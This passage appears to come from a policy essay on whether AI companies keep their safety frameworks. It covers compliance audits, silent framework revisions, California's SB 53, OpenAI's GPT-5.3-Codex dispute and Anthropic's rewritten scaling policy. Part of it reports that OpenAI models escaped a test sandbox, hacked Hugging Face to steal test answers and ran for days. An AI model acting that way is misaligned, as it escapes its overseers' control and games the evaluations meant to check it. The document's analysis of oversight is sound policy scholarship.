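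Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two of them independently answered each question for all sixteen companies. The two agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft.

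A company can score zero in this audit and still have kept its commitment, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. For example, the company may have excellent security and prefer not to describe it. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reports, so companies had not agreed to prove that they were keeping the others. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, and especially whether they acted differently because of it. Such reports would directly address whether the commitments constrain companies, though the companies would be judging themselves.

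The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation, uses a broader method. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas, and their grades were averaged. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are not rates of compliance, because they also reflect things like military work and lobbying, and a company that kept all its promises could still get a poor grade for having promised little.

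These audits measure what companies did or disclosed, not how often they explained a missed commitment. It is often unclear whether a company missed a commitment at all. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments in safety frameworks so vague that outsiders had trouble determining whether companies had kept them. OpenAI later relied on this kind of uncertainty when it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" in a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

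### How often companies admit to a weaker promise

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which studies changes to the frameworks themselves, comes closest to counting companies' explanations. The Seoul signatories promised to be open about any change of approach and to give their reasons, so a company that quietly drops a commitment from its framework has arguably missed a second commitment.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. For each material change, such as a "must" that became a "may", he asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change. He counted a change as announced if the account identified it and its direction, partly announced if the account named only the general subject, and silent otherwise.

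Companies published some account of eight of the revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140 (36%), partly announced 134 (34%) and did not mention 118 (30%). xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

Zhu found that 230 of the changes to existing commitments, or three-quarters, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Across all twelve revisions, companies clearly announced only 57 of these 230 changes, about a quarter. For example, OpenAI had said in an early version that it would "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not include this one.

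When companies published an account, they did not announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu points out that decoupling predicts this difference, since an organisation that keeps up a formal structure for outsiders has reason to publicise the rules it adds and say less about those it loosens. He does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write these accounts may be more interested in the new rules.

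Effort was also a poor guide to candour. Longer accounts were only slightly more complete, with a rank correlation of −0.24 between an account's length and the share of changes it left unannounced. The number of separate changes an account listed was more closely related to that share, with a correlation of −0.58. With only eight revisions, either figure could be far off.

The study has other weaknesses. A language model did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the changes independently. Announced and partly announced changes were hard to distinguish consistently. Zhu also left out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up text showing every edit, so the totals somewhat understate the industry's openness. Announcing a change also differs from justifying it, since a company can list a change without a reason or give a general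 reason that covers changes it never lists.

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, anyone could see that day that the model card was missing, and Google offered two explanations within ten days. By contrast, noticing that a clause has disappeared from a framework requires comparing two long documents line by line, and companies left most of these removals unannounced. Companies seem to explain the departures that other people are likely to notice. This is good evidence that they care about their audience, but much weaker evidence that the commitments restrain them when nobody is checking.

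## What changes when the law requires compliance and an explanation?

A company risks little by quietly dropping a promise from its safety framework if nobody compares the two versions. California has tried to raise that risk with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to justify important changes.

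### What the statute requires

The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), such a developer must:

- "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
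- publish any "material modification" to the framework, with "a justification for that modification", within 30 days;
- publish a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow the framework;
- make no "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it is following the framework.

A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how severe the violation is. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group can complain but can't take the company to court under this law.

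The law requires a developer to justify changing its framework, but explaining a violation of the framework doesn't make it lawful. The law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception doesn't cover failures to comply. A developer that sincerely misreads its own framework could therefore avoid a penalty for saying it had complied but still owe one for not complying.

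However, the developer can rewrite the framework first. The statute sets no standard for a good justification, and the developer decides most of what the framework promises. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". Legislators had already cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, and added the good-faith exception.

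### What a compulsory explanation is worth

A volunteered excuse is evidence of a norm because the speaker could have kept quiet. Once the law punishes silence, even a company that doesn't care about the standard will write something to avoid the fine. In the earlier illustration, a careful justification was 9 times as likely if a norm constrained the company as if there was no norm. Suppose a legal duty raises those probabilities to 0.97 and 0.9. The ratio falls to about 1.1, so a careful justification would raise a 50% belief in constraint only to 52%.

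The law may still make companies behave better, since the fine adds to what they lose by breaking the rule. So they can become more constrained even as their explanations become worse evidence of that constraint.

A company's explanation can still help show whether the norm constrains it. Some reasons limit what a developer may do next in a way outsiders can check. If 40% of developers constrained by the norm give such a reason, but only 10% of those engaged in ritual do, giving one has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the ritual group learns to copy the form of these reasons and does so 30% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.3.

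Requiring explanations by law also makes them easier to test. Every large developer has to publish them, so researchers aren't limited to companies that volunteer them. A false statement can lead to a fine. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report violations to the Attorney General. Their reports could reveal what managers discussed in private, although the law exempts the reports from public records requests.

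### How British companies explain themselves

Britain has required explanations of this kind from listed companies since the 1990s. Under the "comply or explain" rule, a company states each year whether it followed a code of corporate governance and gives its reasons where it did not. The code recommends, for example, that the chair and the chief executive be different people. It is mainly up to shareholders to decide whether the reasons are good enough.

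In a 2010 paper, Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 non-financial British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative reasons. For example, a statement that the board considers its arrangements appropriate would fit any company and any departure.

In related work on these companies, Arcot and Bruno found that those with a genuine reason for departing from the code performed better than the rest, including those that complied in full. This may be because well-run companies find it easier to give good reasons. Still, the finding suggests that readers could learn something from the content of an explanation when every company had to provide one.

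In a 2013 study, David Seidl, Paul Sanderson and John Roberts examined 257 listed companies in Britain and Germany. Some companies disclosed that they had departed from a recommendation but gave no reason, or only described what they did instead. Others pointed to their size or circumstances, which is close to an applicability challenge. Others argued that the recommendation itself was bad, which is a validity challenge. Poor explanations were common across Europe. A 2009 study for the European Commission rated the explanation insufficient in over 60% of the cases where companies had not followed a recommendation.

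A standard phrase is enough as an explanation when readers don't penalise it. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li suggested in 2006 that investors excused persistent non-compliance as long as the company's shares did well. If so, a better explanation would have gained the company little.

Compliance in Britain rose while the duty to explain was in force, so the British record does not show that the duty was useless. Some companies may have complied because that was easier than explaining. But investor pressure could also account for the rise, and a company can separate its two top jobs without changing how it is run.

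SB 53 differs from the British system because a state official enforces it rather than shareholders, and because an explanation doesn't excuse a breach. The British experience is most relevant to the justifications that developers must publish when they amend their frameworks. Because there is no standard for these justifications, we should expect many to become routine.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

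The first public dispute over the law began within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a rating for models that could remove the bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests. In one test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. OpenAI gave the model the rating associated with these thresholds as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model deserved it.

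Under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one consequence of the rating is that the company must have safeguards against misalignment before using such a model on a large scale internally. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The safeguards might include monitors that can stop a dangerous action or limits on what the model can access.

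The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. This is an applicability challenge, like OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1, but this time anyone can compare it with a detailed text.

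| Subject | Framework of April 2025 | System card of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards apply | To large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, with no condition about autonomy | Only when the model also has long-range autonomy |
| Why autonomy matters | A model able to evade controls could undermine OpenAI's oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | The same phrase defines when the safeguards apply |
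| Proof that a model lacks autonomy | Evaluations show that it cannot act autonomously in the way the threat requires | No robust evaluations exist, so OpenAI relies on proxies |
| Adequacy of safeguards | A safeguards report sets out the protections and how well they work | Current monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for such a report |

### Which reading is better?

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the cybersecurity row, though in the column describing the risk, not the one listing the safeguards. If the safeguards exist to reduce that risk, it makes some sense to require them only where the risk can arise. The framework also calls the listed measures "guidelines" and accepts lack of autonomy as one way to show that a model is safe.

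The critics rely on the safeguards column, which contains no such condition. A separate table requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for a model rated High in any of the tracked categories. OpenAI could argue that this requirement covers only models with long-range autonomy, because it is in the row on that ability, but its wording does not include that condition either. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

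*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, appeared before anyone had a stake in this dispute. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but added "probably". This suggests that the critics' reading was the natural one and that a careful reader could still have some doubt.

Even if OpenAI is right about the condition, it still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence on this was mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. But American government testers saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself reported signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led the field in completing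 tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also assumed that the model was dangerous at hacking because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy because it had no evidence otherwise. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the same caution should have applied to both abilities. This seems the most damaging objection, because it holds even under OpenAI's own reading. OpenAI probably fell short of its framework, though a court could reasonably disagree because the framework leaves so much to the company's judgement.

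OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing a justification within 30 days. Instead, it called its note a clarification and promised to make the meaning more explicit in later versions. If the note narrowed the rule, it was actually a modification. OpenAI may have noticed the problem late, as it said, or it may not have wanted to be seen weakening a safeguard just before a release that seemed to need it.

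OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the note with the model, before the Midas Project accused it of anything, and for admitting that its monitoring could not prevent harm. But we can't assume it volunteered these statements, because SB 53 required it to report on how it had followed its framework, and leaving out a known gap might have made that report misleading. The law may have led OpenAI to report honestly on safeguards without getting it to implement them.

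Mowshowitz also objected that the law penalises OpenAI for making a demanding promise and being open about its progress, while a company that promised less would face no penalty. This gives developers a reason to make their legally binding frameworks vague. Gallagher reports that Anthropic complied with the law through a separate document much thinner than its main safety policy.

### When the excuse no longer fitted

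OpenAI's explanation implied that a model with both a High cybersecurity rating and long-range autonomy would need the safeguards. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

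The models reportedly ran on their own for days, and OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, recalled February's explanation and asked, "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI could perhaps have replied that a test doesn't count as large-scale internal use. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, but it promised a technical report after a review.

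A Critical rating is much more demanding, because the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached that threshold, and it paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. It also announced that it was monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing, with a system that can trigger a response to interrupt dangerous activity. In February it had reviewed its models' actions only afterward.

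This is better evidence of constraint than anything in the February dispute. OpenAI said that the new protections had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it seems to have given up something it wanted. However, we know this mostly from the company, and pausing "some" work may be less than the halt the framework describes. The hack also gave OpenAI strong reasons to improve its security, even without a published framework. The sequence suggests that OpenAI changed its conduct more because of an embarrassing accident than because of the disputed clause.

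### What the Attorney General has done

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. In August he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena could reveal whether staff considered the framework binding when they decided what to run, something system cards are unlikely to show.

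The Midas Project had meanwhile also alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its Astra releases, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had committed to publishing such assessments, including for loss of control over a model. A court should find it easier to decide whether a document is missing than whether a safeguard was required.

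In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI over the cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim about harm to the community that does not require proof that a company broke its own framework. These accusations resemble the Midas Project's complaint in February, but a court could decide the case without settling what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

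The lawsuit nevertheless makes it riskier for a company to rely on a weak excuse. Until then, the visible threat was a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and Mowshowitz wrote that he would not have delayed the Codex release by even a day to avoid such fines. A long lawsuit can also take up managers' time, expose internal documents and worry investors. Companies may therefore start writing more careful explanations, which would make it even harder to tell respect for the norm from fear of the Attorney General.

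### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, about a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development. The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Its support for a stricter rule may reflect commitment to the norm, but there are several other possible explanations.

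OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". It had just learned how much damage a model can do before release, so a sincere change of mind is plausible. The proposal would also address a gap in SB 53, which requires reports of certain serious incidents but does not specify how developers must monitor their models during training.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suggested that the new rules could protect OpenAI by raising smaller competitors' costs. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it warned Governor Gavin Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs that new ones often cannot. However, the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the proposal would burden small companies only if legislators also widened the law's scope. Kimura accepted that the rules might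 also be necessary.

The company also had its reputation to repair. It made the proposal in the month Bonta announced his investigation, when it had good reason to show regulators and investors that it took security seriously. It had already begun to monitor Astra during training and testing, so a law requiring such monitoring would add little to OpenAI's costs but could force large rivals to spend as much.

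These motives are compatible, and the public record does not show which of them mattered most. We would learn more from OpenAI's position on rules that would impose new burdens on it. Legislators removed independent audits and the original $10 million maximum penalty from the bill, and support for either would be harder to explain as self-interest.

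## What does it show when a developer rewrites its commitment and explains why?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. In the new version, Anthropic no longer promised to stop building more powerful models whenever safeguards fell behind. A company that changes a rule before breaking it has no violation to excuse, but Anthropic still published a long explanation.

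### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a similar framework. It matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, was mainly for models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

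Anthropic's original policy, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said that if its models were about to outgrow its safeguards, the company would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until it could follow the matching safety procedures. Similar wording survived until 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable.

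The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

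### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop if safeguards are not ready, with an exception for reckless rivals | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
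| Models able to do an entry-level researcher's work | Anthropic must make a formal case that it has dealt with the risks | No such case required |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular thresholds | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |
| Future safety work | Requirements | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker.

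Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will tighten if rivals are careful or far behind.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the capability thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade others to act,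 but it had only a weak case to show them.

Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became really dangerous, it could work with governments on safeguards too difficult for one company to implement alone. Instead, policymakers had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first.

The last reason was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. A RAND report on protecting models from theft described its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

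Anthropic's justification depends mostly on that last reason. Ambiguous thresholds alone don't justify dropping a pause, since a company can treat an unclear case as dangerous, and Anthropic had done so before. Slow government action makes a lone pause less useful but not impossible. Anthropic argues that a pause would be very long and would make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. That may be right, but the company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

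In Morse and Pratt's terms, Anthropic challenged the validity of its own rule. Challenging its applicability would have been easier. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, though it admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It could have kept making that judgement about each new model. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thought the old policy encouraged such judgements, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have dire consequences for the company.

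Anthropic therefore passed up an excuse that would probably have drawn less criticism, which is some evidence of candour. The rewrite also spared it from finding an excuse for every later model.

### Did the promise ever bind anyone?

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors bind him. In an earlier exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, someone complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy.

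These critics think a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Mowshowitz adds that people relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future cooperation between developers and governments harder. He still thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old rule.

Karnofsky replies that he always expected the first version of such a policy to change a lot. He had worked with METR, which evaluates AI models, to develop the idea in 2023. He says the policies were meant to make companies prepare safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. Hubinger says he was explaining where the policy's lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science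 officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Anthropic's own documents support the critics' account of what the company communicated. Its summary of the October 2024 revision refers to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The introduction to version 3.4 describes the previous policy as a commitment to keep risks acceptable whatever other developers did. That description leaves out the exception, so it makes the policy sound stricter than it was. Drake Thomas, an employee who supports the new version, conceded that the original text and many staff statements had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments. He called this poor judgement and said that it deserved criticism. Karnofsky seems to have been more careful, and Habryka accepts that Karnofsky's account has been consistent.

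A promise that a company can rewrite may still constrain the company if rewriting it is slow or embarrassing. Karnofsky started pushing for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and it took a year. During that year the old policy still applied, and Anthropic had to meet ASL-3.

### Safeguards that Anthropic might not have built

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its latest model was low, though it did not know whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with weapons.

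Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy. Good classifiers need work from many departments with other priorities. Engineers have to build them into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff have to deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked, and the companies that host Claude have to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he is confident that Anthropic put in so much because of the policy.

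This testimony directly addresses what Anthropic would have done without the rule. It comes from someone who helped invent such policies and wants them to succeed. Some other developers also added classifiers against biological weapons. They may have been copying Anthropic, or perhaps any leading company would have added such classifiers by then.

After activating the safeguards, Anthropic published a report on how it met the standard. Karnofsky says that when staff later discussed loosening the filters, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk, without ruling them out. If so, having to give reasons affected decisions before there was any breach to excuse. But he doesn't name a change that staff abandoned because they couldn't explain it.

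On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also made ASL-3 easier to meet by narrowing the list of attackers its security had to stop from stealing a model. The old text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic published a marked-up text showing the edit. But it made the change in the same month that it introduced the safeguards, while it was preparing to meet the standard.

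Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Hubinger had cited a similar promise as one reason to believe that the policy could eventually halt development. The revision that dropped the promise also added new thresholds above ASL-3, so Anthropic was still planning for stronger models.

### The price at which the promise gave way

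The next requirements would have been far harder to meet. Although Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, Karnofsky says people generally understood them to include protecting models from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time except by pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone.

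So the company kept the rule when the cost was, in its own description, reasonable, and changed it before the cost became enormous. Call the cost of meeting ASL-3 *c₃*, the cost of the higher levels *c₄*, and the cost of publicly rewriting the policy *R*, which includes the trust lost by doing so. If Anthropic was comparing these costs, its conduct implies that

*c₃ < R < c₄*

On this reading, the policy could make Anthropic do things it would not otherwise have done, as long as doing them hurt the company less than abandoning the policy would. This reading depends on Karnofsky being right that the company would not have built the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. The policy may also constrain Anthropic less now, since people who stopped trusting its commitments in February cannot be disappointed in the same way again.

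The new policy's threshold for automated research is based on an old one that would have required much stronger security. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had reworded the threshold since February, so the comparison is rough. If METR is right, the company may have removed its most expensive obligation about five months before it would have taken effect.

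Anthropic explained itself before acting, which is usually a good sign. But Mowshowitz reports that the board had approved the changes only very recently, and the policy took effect the day the company announced it, so the public could object only after the decision was final. Staff had seen drafts for months and could object during that time.

### Keeping the rule and adding an exception

Anthropic could have kept its promise and relied on the exception for reckless rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar exception, which allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it will not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other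 developer's.

A clause like this is an applicability challenge written in advance. It gives critics a firmer basis for objecting than a rewrite does, because the ordinary rule remains in place and OpenAI has to announce each departure from it. Requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's also helps, because if two developers both did this, neither could cite the other's weaker safeguards as a reason to drop below them. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and a company under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to think they are not.

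Williams and Freund see another problem with relying on an exception, which is that a company that wanted to go ahead would be tempted to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot. They concluded that Anthropic did better to drop the promise openly, although their first reaction had been rather negative. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause.

Anthropic's new policy still lets it justify going ahead by pointing out that rivals impose similar risks. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Under these rules the argument takes more work to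 make and is easier to examine, but Anthropic has not promised to stop if the argument is poor.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that pausing alone would only help its competitors. Any developer can say the same, including those Anthropic considers reckless. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite version 3.0 when they weaken their own promises. Anthropic could hardly object to those companies' reasoning, though it could ask them to publish reports as detailed as its own.

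### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated research; made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers |
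| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; changed the rules for updates on individual models |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose redactions; limited who must receive the unredacted report |

None of these versions restored the general promise to pause. Version 3.2 gave more power to people outside management, which a company interested only in appearances would have had less reason to do. Version 3.4 made public redactions easier to notice, but it also reduced how many employees must be given the complete Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth.

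The research threshold has been hard to define. Version 3.4 clarifies that Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. The company argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. Under this clarification, researchers could come to depend heavily on AI without triggering the strictest rules.

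Anthropic has meanwhile met several of the goals on its roadmap. By April it had launched its planned, ambitious security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters. The system had to match or beat the combined efforts of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws.

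This is useful work, but it is weak evidence that the roadmap constrains Anthropic. The company chose goals it considered achievable and judges for itself whether it has met them. One early goal was only to launch some projects. As Downs and colleagues argued about treaties, good compliance means little if the rules aren't demanding. We would learn more from a missed goal, especially if Anthropic then delayed a product to catch up.

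### What an outside reviewer found

The new Risk Reports give outsiders something to criticise. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, in which the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under restrictive terms. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they did not change any conclusions during the company's review.

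Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Non-public examples also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

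Anthropic accepted an embarrassing review when its policy probably did not yet require one, and METR got much wider access to internal data for its November review. A company that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny could have used its veto or found a friendlier reviewer. But reviewers can't stop anything, because the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. We would need to find a decision that a review changed before counting the reviews as evidence of constraint.

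### A delay that no rule required

Such a decision may have followed within weeks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he published a sequel announcing that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

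Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects, Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The published policy does not seem to have required the delay. Under that policy, a leading developer has to wait only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic probably lacked such evidence, since Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He explained the delay by saying that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment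 and security before training its next generation of models. Anthropic had therefore briefly done what it once promised, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause when safeguards fell behind.

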